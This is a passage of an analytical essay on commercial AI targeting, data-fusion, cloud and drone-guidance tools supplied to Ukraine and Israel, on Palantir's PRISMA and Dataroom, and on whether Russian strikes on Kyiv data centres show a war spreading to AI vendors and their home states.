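# Commercial AI tools in proxy wars and the risk of drawing in third parties

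## What the tools do, who supplies them, and how a war can spread to a supplier

Private companies now sell warring states software that finds targets, sorts intelligence, plans strikes and steers drones, often in wars that the companies' home states have not formally joined. A company that does this is a vendor, whether it sells software, cloud services, data or hardware with AI on board. Its home state, whose laws and export licences govern the sale, is the supplier state. The best-known cases come from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, and Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The other side may treat the vendor or the supplier state as part of the enemy's war effort and retaliate against it.

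In August 2024, Russian jamming disabled the reconnaissance drones of a group of Ukrainian special operators near Dnipro, so they launched an American V-BAT drone instead. It flew about 100 kilometres past the front line and found Russian Buk air-defence launchers, which the Ukrainians then destroyed with HIMARS, an American rocket system. Shield AI, a San Diego company, makes both the V-BAT and Hivemind, the autonomy software it runs on. This account comes from the company itself. Its president gave it to GovExec (*US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW*, 2024), and a company representative gave much the same outline to Rozouvan (*Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*, 2025).

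### The kill chain and the products that serve it

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, approving the strike, carrying it out and checking the damage. Foreign companies sell products for almost every step.

Finding a target starts with images and signals. By February 2024, at least eighteen American technology companies were directly supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs, according to *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025). Maxar, Planet Labs and BlackSky supply satellite surveillance. Primer and Recorded Future supply software that analyses intelligence. Recorded Future's software draws on the open web, the dark web and technical sources. Signals analysis sorts radio traffic and other emissions in a similar way. These firms sell information, and some also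 sell it to newspapers and insurers.

The information is also spread across dozens of systems that cannot easily share it, so a commander may wait hours or days for a usable picture. Data-fusion software brings the information together, and its best-known supplier is Palantir, an American data-analysis company. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Palantir's Gotham platform gathers satellite, radar and sensor data, bank transactions and social media posts and looks for links between events, objects and people. The company has claimed that most of Ukraine's targeting runs through its software, but Bienvenue and colleagues note that independent verification is limited. Ukraine also has its own battle-management system, Delta, which it has developed since 2016, partly to keep data fusion under national control.

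Fusion software filters and ranks battlefield data as well as collecting it. In *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen, a master's student in security studies, argues that this filtering and ranking shapes a decision before any officer makes it, because the officer chooses from what is on the screen. The essay is a conceptual argument and offers no case in which a ranking changed a strike, but it fairly describes what customers are paying for.

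A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets, routes or priorities for a human to approve. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, uses one called PRISMA for long-range drone raids. According to The Insider, PRISMA uses the interception points, radar coverage and flight paths of earlier raids to look for gaps in Russian air defence, and can analyse thousands of routes at once. It is unclear who built it. *Ukraine's Most Secretive Military Unit* (Revishvili, 2026) describes a planning process in an HUR strike unit where the leadership sets the targets, commanders propose ways to hit them, and AI then analyses routes, which is a narrower role than the phrase "AI targeting" suggests.

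The human role can also become very small. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that parts of the company's platform can run automatically from sensor to weapon once an operator has approved the target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link. The company's UK defence lead said a human stays in the loop and the system adapts to what the military requires, which leaves the customer to decide how much the human does.

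All of these tools run on cloud hosting. A military rents storage and computing power in a vendor's data centres and runs its own or the vendor's software there. The dominant companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, sell general-purpose services and may know little about what a given customer does with them. The evidence from Gaza looks so different from the evidence from Ukraine because cloud hosting is the main thing American vendors have supplied in Gaza, while in Ukraine it is one of several layers.

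The last type of tool is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone to a chosen target over the final stretch, even if the radio link is lost. Ukraine's FP-1 and FP-2 drones need a pilot on a live link, which Russian jammers can break, so units have turned to drones that depend on it less, as Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) explains. The most prominent is the Hornet, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy (formerly Swift Beat). The Hornet's software compares the camera image with reference pictures of military equipment, looking for details such as a vehicle's size, the black number plates of the Russian army, or a painted Z. It then offers the operator a choice of targets to confirm. The drone can lock on from 300 to 500 metres and dive by itself.

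The Insider writes that when the link fails, the Hornet selects a target and attacks it on its own, which goes well beyond terminal guidance. But Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* found it very difficult to establish what the AI decides in a given strike; Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the piloting system and the Ukrainian army did not answer. An interviewee told the think tank CEPA that AI-assisted targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings, where trees confuse the algorithms and a glint on a puddle can pass for a vehicle.

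These tools are already used at scale. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used that many Hornets in the three months to September 2026. Outside confirmation covers only a small part of the campaign. *Ukraine using AI drones to strike vital convoys supplying Russian troops* (BBC News, 2026) verified footage of at least 14 attacks on supply vehicles from a single week in May. One strike may also depend on several vendors. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian crews have fitted Hornets with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

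### How software differs from a shipment of shells

Software vendors stay involved after delivery. This makes it much harder for a supplier of software to say that its part ended on delivery than for a government that sends artillery shells. Modern fighter jets also come with contractors, spare parts and updates, but a software vendor's involvement is closer and continuous.

Updates are the clearest example. Fortune (2026) reports that David Petraeus, the retired American general, said software updates in Ukraine arrive in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks. He was talking about Ukraine's own systems, so the figures do not directly apply to foreign vendors. But Palantir keeps a small team of local specialists in Kyiv who adapt its software to the needs of the front. An adversary could reasonably see each change as a new act of help, and the supplier state probably learns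 little about the tenth revision from an export licence written for the original product.

That team is also an example of vendor staff working close to operations. Shield AI (2025) announced in a press release that its "Kyiv-based operations team" had completed more than 130 V-BAT sorties alongside Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, some for training and some in support of operational missions. The release does not make clear who was operating the drones, which matters because civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their legal protection from attack while they do so. Whoever was operating the drones, a Russian missile could kill a vendor's employees in Kyiv, including foreign nationals, without the war spreading beyond Ukraine.

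Unlike a supplier of shells, a vendor of AI tools can often restrict their use after delivery by closing an account, blocking a region or withholding an update. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This power lets a vendor restrain a customer, but it also makes continued service look like a choice, which an adversary can hold against the company and its government. Vendors have less control when the software runs on the weapon itself, because a drone built to finish its attack without a radio link can also do so without the vendor's permission.

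Suppliers also receive data from the war. In January 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described the Dataroom, a secure environment that Palantir helped to build, where Ukrainian defence companies train and test their algorithms on battlefield data. By May, Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, counted more than 100 companies there, training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets. Access is not limited to Ukrainians. Fedorov said in March that the ministry was giving its corporate partners real battlefield data, and The Insider names Schmidt's company as one that benefits. A shell manufacturer learns very little from its product after delivery, whereas an AI vendor comes out of the war with a better product that it can sell at home. In July 2026 the Hornet appeared in a demonstration at a US Marine exercise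 in California. Moscow could easily portray that as the American military learning from strikes on Russian soldiers.

Finally, an attack on a supplier's systems can also harm its civilian customers. Palantir's Foundry platform helps Ukraine's economy ministry set priorities for clearing mines and its education ministry plan school shelters, and banks and large corporations use it too. In a commercial data centre, a hospital's records may share a building, a power supply or even a machine with a military customer's files. The war in Ukraine provided an early example of such harm, involving satellite internet rather than AI. On the day of the invasion, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia hit a network used by the Ukrainian military and belonging to the American company Viasat. The attack also cut the remote connection to thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

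Because of these differences, the older methods of control are poorly suited to AI platforms. Makonnen points out that inspectors can check where a weapon is and who has it, and auditors can check whether a contractor delivered a service, but neither check reveals how a platform affected what a commander identified as a target. According to Bienvenue and colleagues, arms makers have been publicly traded companies for decades, but the newer firms differ in keeping proprietary control of the platforms, data flows and algorithms on which military decisions depend, even after the customer has paid.

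### Are these proxy wars?

In a proxy war, outside states pursue their aims by backing a local belligerent instead of fighting themselves. Russian officials have long called the war in Ukraine a Western proxy war, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also used the term in March 2025. The objection to the term is that Russia is fighting directly, and that Ukraine is defending its own territory and would have reason to do so whatever Washington wanted. The term can also make an invaded country sound like a tool of other states.

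The vendors' behaviour further complicates the label. CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* describes Shield AI's role in those strikes as increasingly important. Yet the Pentagon has argued that strikes deep inside Russia are counterproductive, according to Arhirova and Hatton's *Ukraine says it hit 2 Russian oil refineries* (2026). If an American company is helping with attacks that the American military thinks unwise, "the patron" is not one actor with one aim, though Russia may not care about the difference between the two.

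In the Gaza war, the dispute is over which side counts as a proxy. Israeli officials call Hamas a proxy of Iran, which has armed and funded it, while others stress that Hamas has its own aims and makes its own decisions. The American cloud companies supply Israel, a strong state and long-standing American ally that few analysts would call a proxy in the ordinary sense. But a war can spread to a supplier whether or not its customer is a proxy. This requires only a vendor, a customer at war, and an enemy with some way to reach the vendor or its home state.

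### How the war could reach the supplier

Strategists define horizontal escalation as the widening of a conflict's geographic scope, and vertical escalation as a rise in its intensity. A war that draws in a new participant usually also escalates horizontally, because the newcomer's territory becomes part of it. The Dutch think tank HCSS uses a broader definition of horizontal escalation that includes shifts to another place, time or domain. It also holds that a state escalates when its behaviour crosses a threshold in the eyes of at least one other state. A supplier state can therefore escalate without meaning to or knowing where the threshold was.

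Supplying AI tools could widen a war by several routes:

- The adversary attacks the supplier state itself, for example a factory or an office on its soil. This is the gravest route, and where the supplier belongs to NATO it would raise the question of collective defence.
- It attacks the vendor's property in a third country. Iran's attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026 are the main case. The host country may have had no say in what the servers were doing.
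- It turns to sabotage or cyberattack, as in the Viasat case. These are easier to deny, so the victim has more room to hold back, but also more room to blame the wrong state.
- It arms the supplier's own enemies. Vladimir Putin raised this possibility in June 2024, when he suggested that Russia could send long-range weapons to regions from which others might strike the countries arming Ukraine.
- It imposes sanctions short of force: entry bans, asset seizures, or a stop on the export of parts that the vendor needs.

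The first two routes plainly count as horizontal escalation under the geographic definition, but sanctions do not. Under the HCSS definition, all of them might count. Sanctions are still worth keeping on the list because an adversary that responds to a vendor with an entry ban gives some indication of how far it wants to go.

Threats take less effort than any of these. A perceived co-belligerent is a state that an adversary describes or treats as a participant in the war, whatever its legal status. The adversary's words and actions can differ greatly. A government may denounce a supplier for years without acting against it, or hit a data centre with little warning. The law is a separate matter, and readers need three legal terms to understand the cases.

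A party to an armed conflict is a state that is legally a participant in it, so the law of war applies between that state and the other side. Selling or giving weapons does not usually make a state a party, but lawyers start to disagree when a state helps with particular strikes. Neutrality is the legal position of a state outside the war, which must not help either side militarily. Under the classic rules, from 1907, a neutral state may not supply war material itself, but it need not stop its companies from exporting it. A state can also breach its neutrality without becoming a party.

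An attacker may lawfully target an object only if it is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. A commercial data centre could be a military objective, because the definition depends on what an object does, regardless of who owns it. If the data centre is in a country outside the war, the attacker also needs a separate justification for using force against that country.

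## Palantir in Ukraine: strike planning software and Russia's response

In June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv and offered the company's software for Ukraine's defence. Few heads of large Western technology companies had made that trip. Four years later, Palantir's software helps to plan strikes deep inside Russia, and Russian state media accuse Kyiv of using it to hit civilians. In September 2026, Russia struck a Kyiv data centre that state media described as linked to the company. The evidence that the software led to the accusation, and the accusation to the strike, is weak at several points.

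### From satellite images to strike planning

Palantir's wartime work began with satellite images, according to Shevchenko's (2026) overview for a Ukrainian news channel, *Як Palantir перетворила дані з полів боїв в Україні на "мозок"*. The company's MetaConstellation product combines data from different satellites so that users can quickly get images of a chosen area. The Insider writes that Ukrainian forces use it for reconnaissance and targeting, for instance to spot moved equipment or new fortifications.

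The civilian side of the government adopted the software quickly. Within a year and a half of Karp's visit, six Ukrainian ministries were using Palantir's platforms, according to the technology site dev.ua. In March 2024 Ukraine's economy minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, signed an agreement in London with Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe. Time magazine had already reported that Ukrainian forces were using the company's tools to analyse intelligence and plan operations. In 2026 the defence ministry, the armed forces and a defence intelligence research institute also became partners, according to UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview with Karp in a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

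Karp met Zelenskyy again on 12 May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, used the meeting to present what Ukraine wanted next: better detection and interception of Shaheds (the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities), faster command systems, analysis of combat data, target detection and mission planning. Some of these are for air defence, but mission planning also covers raids on Russian refineries.

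Palantir also sells its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects large language models to a customer's data. When an operator asks a question, the platform proposes several courses of action and forecasts the likely outcome. The Insider describes this product in general terms, so it is hard to know how much Ukrainian units rely on it.

The Dataroom has the narrower purpose of improving air defence. Officials want to identify all aerial targets and intercept at least 95 per cent of them. The Insider reports that the interception rate for Shaheds rose from 83 to 91 per cent in six months, so the share getting through fell by almost half. But Ukraine was also fielding new interceptor drones, and The Insider does not say how much of the gain, if any, came from models trained in the Dataroom.

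Shooting down drones over Kyiv is among the most defensive kinds of military work, so the Dataroom alone would give Russia a poor pretext for retaliation. The commercial relationship is harder to judge. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that public releases do not specify the data rights or commercial terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Palantir may reuse what it learns from Ukrainian records, or what would happen to the trained models if the partnership ended.

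### How PRISMA plans a raid

On 28 May 2026, CNN (2026) broadcast a report by Nick Paton Walsh from a unit of the HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. The unit was helping to launch 200 attack drones at Russia that night. About 20 were to leave from the field where Walsh stood, while crews launched others from three or four nearby sites. At the unit's base, a screen showed dozens of Ukrainian drones moving across Russia, with coordinates and what Walsh called "AI-powered" targets pulsing faster than he could read. The commander, call sign Vector, said that the unit worked from dozens of places with no common centre and that the software let it handle thousands of drones.

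The software on the screens was PRISMA, which searches records of earlier raids for gaps in Russian air defence. Khomenko writes in *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* that these records include the places where Russian crews shot drones down and signs of air-defence activity. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) also lists the density of fire on particular stretches. According to Khomenko, operators can use the results to change flight plans during a raid.

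If, for example, a first wave loses eight drones near one river crossing while two that took a longer route get through, this suggests an active air-defence battery at the crossing and a gap along the longer route. The software can then send the next wave that way. This method can fail because batteries move, so a gap at one in the morning may be gone by three, and because the two drones may have got through by luck. Neither Khomenko nor RBC-Ukraine explains how the software discounts old or sparse data.

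Decoys probably help produce the record. Vector told CNN that his unit had sent hundreds of them, some empty and some with a small explosive charge. *Ukraine Deploys "100s" of Decoys With Long Range Strikes, Confusing Russians* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Kyiv Post article, explains that a jet-powered decoy looks like a missile on Russian radar. A crew that fires at it wastes an interceptor and reveals its own position, which an armed decoy can then attack. The article does not connect those positions to PRISMA, but a program that works from interception points could obviously use them. The article also credits the HUR's software with coordinating flight times and countermeasures against jamming, so that drones reach a target from several directions at once and overload the radars there.

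The numbers in these accounts deserve some caution. Vector spoke of working with thousands of drones. RBC-Ukraine reported this as controlling thousands of drones in flight at once, and wrote under its headline that the system processes more than a thousand enemy targets. The Insider referred to thousands of routes. The wave that CNN watched had 200 drones, and Naber (2026), in *'This War Has Now Reached Your Homes'*, put Ukraine's average at 200 to 300 a night. Software could easily compare thousands of possible routes for a few hundred drones, so The Insider's version is the most plausible of the three.

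It is also unclear how much a person decides once the drones are in the air. In the HUR planning process that Revishvili described, the leadership chooses the targets and AI later analyses routes. According to RBC-Ukraine, Vector plans strikes in real time. Neither account makes clear whether an operator must approve each new route or whether the software applies it unless someone objects. This matters even for a fixed target such as a refinery, because a new route changes which towns the drones fly over and so where they may fall when Russian crews hit them.

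Karp told UNITED24 Media that humans should be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". On a long-range drone, that depends on whether the operator still has a link to it. NPR's *Inside a secretive Ukrainian team launching deep drone strikes at Russia* (2026) describes a soldier in a different deep-strike unit who rests a laptop on a drone to check its flight plan before launch. The article does not mention PRISMA or Palantir.

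RBC-Ukraine calls AI-planned raids significantly more effective than conventional launches but gives no figure. NPR reports that Russia still intercepts most Ukrainian long-range drones. Both could be true, since a raid of 200 drones can set a refinery on fire even if only a few arrive. Measuring PRISMA's contribution would require comparing raids with and without it against similar defences, and the HUR has good reason to keep that data secret.

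### Who made PRISMA

In the command post scene, Walsh does not say whose software it is. He refers to "a series of laptops" and Vector to "the software". The Insider points out that nobody in CNN's video says the name PRISMA either, though it is visible in the upper left corner of the maps in several shots.

By 1 June, Ukrainian outlets had named Palantir as the maker of PRISMA. Khomenko, RBC-Ukraine and prm.ua's *Deep Inside Russia* (2026) all give CNN as their source. They refer to a CNN report of 31 May, which may have contained more than the broadcast three days earlier. Even so, their accounts do not fit together well. In prm.ua's version, Vector speaks of "our own software", which would suggest Ukrainian developers. That summary is not careful, though, since it gives the range of the Liutyi drone as more than 320 kilometres where CNN has over 1,200 miles. The Kyiv Post article calls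 the software "custom-built" and names no company. Shevchenko's overview also attributes PRISMA to Palantir, but it links to Khomenko's article for this and so adds no independent confirmation.

Another possibility is that PRISMA is a layer on top of Palantir's Gotham, with algorithms adapted to mass drone raids. The Insider attributes this suggestion to Archangel of the Special Forces, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel. It would explain why some accounts treat the software as Ukrainian and others as American. A customer could plausibly build such a tool this way, but the suggestion is still a guess from a source with an interest in the answer.

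Both sides have something to gain from Palantir's name. Ukraine can point to it as a sign of American backing, and Russian commentators can point to it as a sign that America is in the war. Direct US aid to Ukraine has fallen by 99 per cent under President Trump, according to Kiel Institute figures cited by NPR, so Ukraine has more reason to show that backing. The HUR decides what visitors can film. When Naber's team visited Vector's unit in June, they could not bring phones or film the faces of intelligence staff, and had to alter the staff's voices in any video. If CNN worked under similar rules, the HUR probably knew that the word PRISMA was on screen and did not mind.

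### How much of the targeting is Palantir's

Karp himself has claimed that Palantir handles most of Ukraine's targeting, but he was more modest in the 2026 interview with UNITED24 Media. He praised the targeting system that Ukraine had built and said "Parts of that system are us", while crediting a large part to the Ukrainians. This later statement does not include a figure or estimate for Palantir's share of targeting. Both statements could be true, because a company could supply a few parts that most targeting passes through.

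The original claim is also hard to test because it is unclear what "most" is a share of. If it means all strikes, small drones flown by live video near the front must make up a large part of the total, and their crews often find targets with their own cameras. If it means only raids on refineries and arms factories deep in Russia, a planning tool at the HUR could be involved in many of them. The claim might therefore be right for long-range raids even if it is badly wrong for the war as a whole.

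Official statements support a narrower claim. Fedorov has said Ukraine uses Palantir's systems to analyse and plan long-range strikes, though The Insider notes that he never directly said Ukrainian forces use Gotham. According to dev.ua, Ukrainian officials and Palantir have both confirmed that the software helps combine intelligence, analyse air strikes and plan strikes on Russian targets. Palantir's demonstration video for Gotham briefly shows a battlefield in Ukraine with icons that may represent military units, but The Insider could not tell whether this was real use or an illustration.

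These statements come from a customer and a supplier who both benefit from the partnership's reputation. *How volunteers with 3D printers make weapons for Ukraine* (Ostrovsky and Patin, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026. According to The Insider, Karp immediately invited Fedorov to take part in a joint project, but he decided to stay in Ukraine. Still, a defence minister had little reason to invent American involvement in strikes that Washington disliked. It is fair to conclude that Palantir's software helps plan long-range strikes, and that nobody outside the partnership can say how much.

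### Delta and the limits of dependence

Ukraine does much of the same work with its own system, Delta. The Insider describes four of its modules. Delta Monitor is an interactive map that shows Ukrainian and Russian positions in real time. Vezha, which means "tower", collects video from Ukrainian drones and analyses it with AI. Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, and Mission Control tracks drone crews' aircraft, launch sites, routes and tasks. Delta also has its own messenger and cloud storage, and a marketplace where units exchange points for drones and jamming equipment. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, called Delta "absolutely incredible" in May 2026.

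On this description, a front-line unit can see a target, pass it on, assign a drone and record the mission inside a Ukrainian system. If Palantir withdrew, or Washington made it withdraw, long-range planning and satellite analysis would probably suffer most, and the daily fighting much less.

However, Delta may contain some Palantir software. The Insider repeats Karp's remarks about a partly American targeting system in its passage on Delta, which suggests that he meant Delta or something connected to it. UNITED24 Media's interview does not identify the parts that Palantir built. A map display would be easy to replace, but software that merges data from dozens of sources would be much harder because every other module relies on its output.

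The training data is divided in a similar way. The Dataroom concentrates on aerial targets, while a separate Ukrainian platform, Avengers Labs, covers a much wider range, including tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, drones and individual infantry soldiers. Avengers Labs holds about 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that Ukrainian defence companies had received access, which lets them train models on the frames without seeing the sensitive material directly. Whether or not Kyiv planned it, a Ukrainian state centre runs the platform with the larger collection and the data most useful for attacking Russian troops.

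Other European governments are also moving to reduce their reliance on the United States, according to Mukhina (2026) in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*. On 11 November 2026 the German defence company Helsing unveiled Clarity, a military AI platform that it pitches as a sovereign alternative to Palantir and other American providers. Helsing promises armies control over their data, AI models and operations, according to Laichter (2026) in *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir's military AI*. Buying Clarity would reduce Washington's leverage over Ukraine but make Germany the supplier state, and Germany is much closer to Russia. Only a system like Delta would reduce the dependence without shifting the risk to another supplier country.

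### The accusation about civilians

On 18 July 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti published *Киев применяет Palantir для ударов по гражданским объектам и мирному населению* ("Kyiv uses Palantir to strike civilian sites and the civilian population"). The article takes the story from the state news agency TASS, which relied on a document from Vasily Prozorov, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, the SBU. According to the article, the SBU supposedly wanted Palantir's technology to gather evidence of Russian war crimes for the International Criminal Court but actually uses it to attack civilians.

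Prozorov's description of the document is much weaker than the headline. He says that it points directly to cooperation between the SBU and Palantir, which is not in dispute, since Palantir advertises its work for Ukraine. Supporting the headline would require evidence that Ukrainian planners used Palantir's software for a particular strike on civilians and that they intended to hit those civilians. A raid planned by software can kill civilians without anyone targeting them, for instance when a damaged drone falls on a block of flats. Such deaths would raise serious questions about the planning, but they would not show that Ukraine uses the software to kill civilians deliberately.

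The reference to the court suggests another motive. If Ukrainian investigators do organise war-crimes evidence with Palantir's software, Moscow has a reason unrelated to drone raids to discredit the company. In any later dispute over the evidence, it could use the accusation that the same software is used to kill civilians.

The headline also accuses Kyiv and presents Palantir as its tool, but does not call the United States an attacker. Some Russian bloggers do call it one. Events in Ukraine, a commentator's newsletter, reported in May 2026 that many of them saw Palantir's activity as contradicting Washington's negotiations with Moscow. The newsletter's author agrees and suspects that Trump's openness to Russia is a bluff to hide growing American support for Ukraine's army.

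Their suspicion has some basis. Palantir's customers include the CIA and the Pentagon. Rozouvan explains in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company's general platform also runs the Maven Smart System, the targeting system it supplies to the American military. A Russian officer could understandably think that such a company would not help bomb Moscow's refineries against the American government's will.

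But there is evidence against the bloggers' assumption that the company's conduct reveals the government's policy. Mukhina reports that Mosley has called backing Ukraine controversial in the United States now, which would be an odd thing to say if the company were carrying out the president's strategy. The Pentagon has also argued against the deep strikes. And because official American aid has dwindled, private companies provide a larger share of the support that remains, which may make Palantir look more like an arm of the American state to Russia.

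### The strikes on Kyiv's data centres

On 17 September 2026, Russia struck the Kyiv data centre of De Novo, a Ukrainian cloud company. The same day, Sputnik, a Russian state outlet for foreign readers, published *Russia Targets Palantir-Linked Data Center in Ukraine, Complicating Kill Chain Targeting* (2026). It quoted a retired colonel, Anatoliy Matviychuk, who said the strikes would create "an information vacuum" and eliminate databases that Ukraine used to target Russian facilities, including some deep inside Russia.

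The next morning, the headline named NATO instead of Palantir. In Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), the military expert Yan Gagin said that an overnight attack on De Novo would significantly affect Ukrainian operations, above all the processing of intelligence data. Ten days later, Sputnik's coverage had widened further. *Russia's Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine's Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026) described daily attacks on telecoms companies and data centres, and named NewTelco, Be-Mobile, the Parkovyi data centre and Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. The analyst Alexei Leonkov said the attacks were meant to undermine Ukraine's ability to wage war, control drones, and run cyber and scam operations inside Russia.

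Matviychuk, Gagin and Leonkov are commentators, and none of them speaks for the Russian defence ministry. If Russia officially said that it hit De Novo because of Palantir, the state would be justifying the strike, and American officials would have to take the statement seriously as a signal. A retired colonel's opinion in a state outlet lets Moscow suggest to foreign readers that it has hit an American system without committing the government to that position. The government can still say something else, or nothing, if Washington complains.

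The commentators' claims about damage are equally weak evidence. Matviychuk and Gagin made their predictions within about a day of the attack, and neither offered a measurement. Better evidence would be records of internet outages, accounts from De Novo and its customers, or a drop in the number or success of Ukrainian raids in the following weeks.

There is also reason to doubt Matviychuk's prediction in particular. Vector told CNN that his unit had no common centre and used dozens of places, and RBC-Ukraine reports that if a strike destroys one of them, the others take over its drones. A strike on a single data centre should not stop such a system. However, the dispersed operators may all depend on the same few servers, and Vector said nothing about servers. De Novo could have hosted something important to the raids, but neither its name nor its location shows that it did.

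### Whether Palantir was the reason

Russia may have attacked Palantir inside Ukraine, where it could reach the company, and spared the United States. If so, the case would be an important precedent of an adversary pursuing an AI vendor while deliberately keeping the war within its existing borders. Alternatively, Russia may have decided to attack Ukraine's digital infrastructure in general, as it had long attacked the power grid, and Palantir's name may have been useful publicity for one strike among many.

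The choice of targets fits Russia's general campaign better than a response to Palantir. Russia would want to hit a mobile operator even if Palantir had no servers in Ukraine, because phone networks carry military as well as civilian traffic and knocking them out wears down the population. Leonkov's list of aims, including the scam calls, has little to do with Palantir's products. Sputnik dropped the company from its headlines after a day, although it still filed the later article under both Palantir and the Pentagon.

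At first sight, the timing fits the Palantir interpretation better. CNN filmed PRISMA in May, the accusation about civilians came in July, and the strike on De Novo followed in September. But other events in those months could also explain the strike. On 18 June Ukraine carried out its largest drone attack yet on the Moscow area and set an oil refinery on fire. Russia would have had good reason to hit back at whatever it thought supported the raids, even if it had never heard of PRISMA. It was already trying to find the people who launch the drones. A soldier in the unit that NPR visited said "We are targets", and the crew left the field as soon as the last drone was in the air.

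If Russia had hit data centres with Palantir workloads sooner or harder than similar ones without them, that would be good evidence that the company's role affected Russian targeting. Showing this would require knowing where Ukraine keeps its Palantir systems, which is presumably secret, and where Russian planners believed they were. Without that information, the general campaign is the safer explanation, because it accounts for all the named targets, while the Palantir explanation accounts well for one at most.

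Both explanations could also be partly right. Russian planners might have drawn up a long list of digital targets and moved De Novo to the top because they believed it held targeting data. In that case, the vendor's presence would have affected the order of the strikes but not caused the campaign, and a hospital or bank with files in the same building would have lost them a few weeks earlier than it otherwise might have.

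Russia has not attacked the United States, but that is weak evidence about AI. Russia has not fired on American territory over HIMARS launchers either, although their role in killing Russian soldiers is far better documented than PRISMA's. The danger of war between two nuclear powers is enough to explain that restraint, and it would protect a software company's headquarters as much as a missile factory. That danger does not protect the company's equipment or staff in Kyiv. It would give much less protection to a data centre in a third country, and none if the attacker were already at war with the United States, as Iran was in 2026.

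## Starlink, satellite imagery and US intelligence: who can restrict the supply

The Russian bloggers who took Palantir's work in Ukraine for American policy assumed that such a company does what its government wants. Satellite services are a better test of that assumption because they were restricted several times between 2022 and 2026, and in most cases there is some evidence of who decided.

### Crimea in 2022

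SpaceX sent the first Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of the invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with drone boats steered over Starlink. The service did not cover the port, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, at first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off working coverage, but corrected this in 2023 after Musk said the coverage had never been on.

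Musk wrote that he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". According to Isaacson, Russia's ambassador in Washington had told Musk that an attack on Crimea could lead to a nuclear response. Later in 2023 Musk added that American sanctions covered Crimea, so SpaceX needed government approval to offer service there. He said he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. If that is right, the company had less discretion than it first seemed, and Washington could have overruled the refusal but did not.

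Musk's company was more cautious than the US government. According to The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States' secret military partnership with Ukraine* (2025), the US Navy was allowed in 2022 to share targeting information for drone attacks on Russian warships just outside Crimea's territorial waters, and the CIA could support operations inside them. That autumn the agency covertly helped Ukrainian drones hit warships in the port of Sevastopol, where SpaceX had declined to provide coverage. Moscow seems to have had trouble working out who was helping. When drones hit the port on 29 October, the Russian defence ministry blamed British specialists, and London denied it.

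So the refusal probably only delayed an attack on the fleet. Russia's main diplomatic response to the October attack was to suspend its part in a deal on Ukrainian grain exports for four days. This is some evidence that Musk overestimated the danger, although Moscow might have reacted more strongly if the American role had been public.

Declining to extend a service is also easier to defend than cutting off one that soldiers are using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered Starlink service cut around Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

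### "Points of interest"

American officers at the US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany, were deciding how much they could tell Ukraine about a target during the same period that Musk was choosing where Starlink would work. Their operation was called Task Force Dragon. According to The New York Times, American and Ukrainian officers set priorities each morning among Russian units, equipment and infrastructure. Intelligence officers from the United States and its allies then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications for Russian positions, and the task force gave the Ukrainians the coordinates. In the war's first year, the task force vetted and oversaw nearly every HIMARS strike.

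Much of the searching was done with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which worked badly at first. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told the radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that its image-recognition models had been trained on images from the Middle East and struggled to identify Russian tanks in snow. The display often lagged by eight seconds because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times. The Americans gathered new images of Russian equipment, retrained the models and repaired the network. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations to Ukraine, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. With Maven's help, the corps shared 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest.

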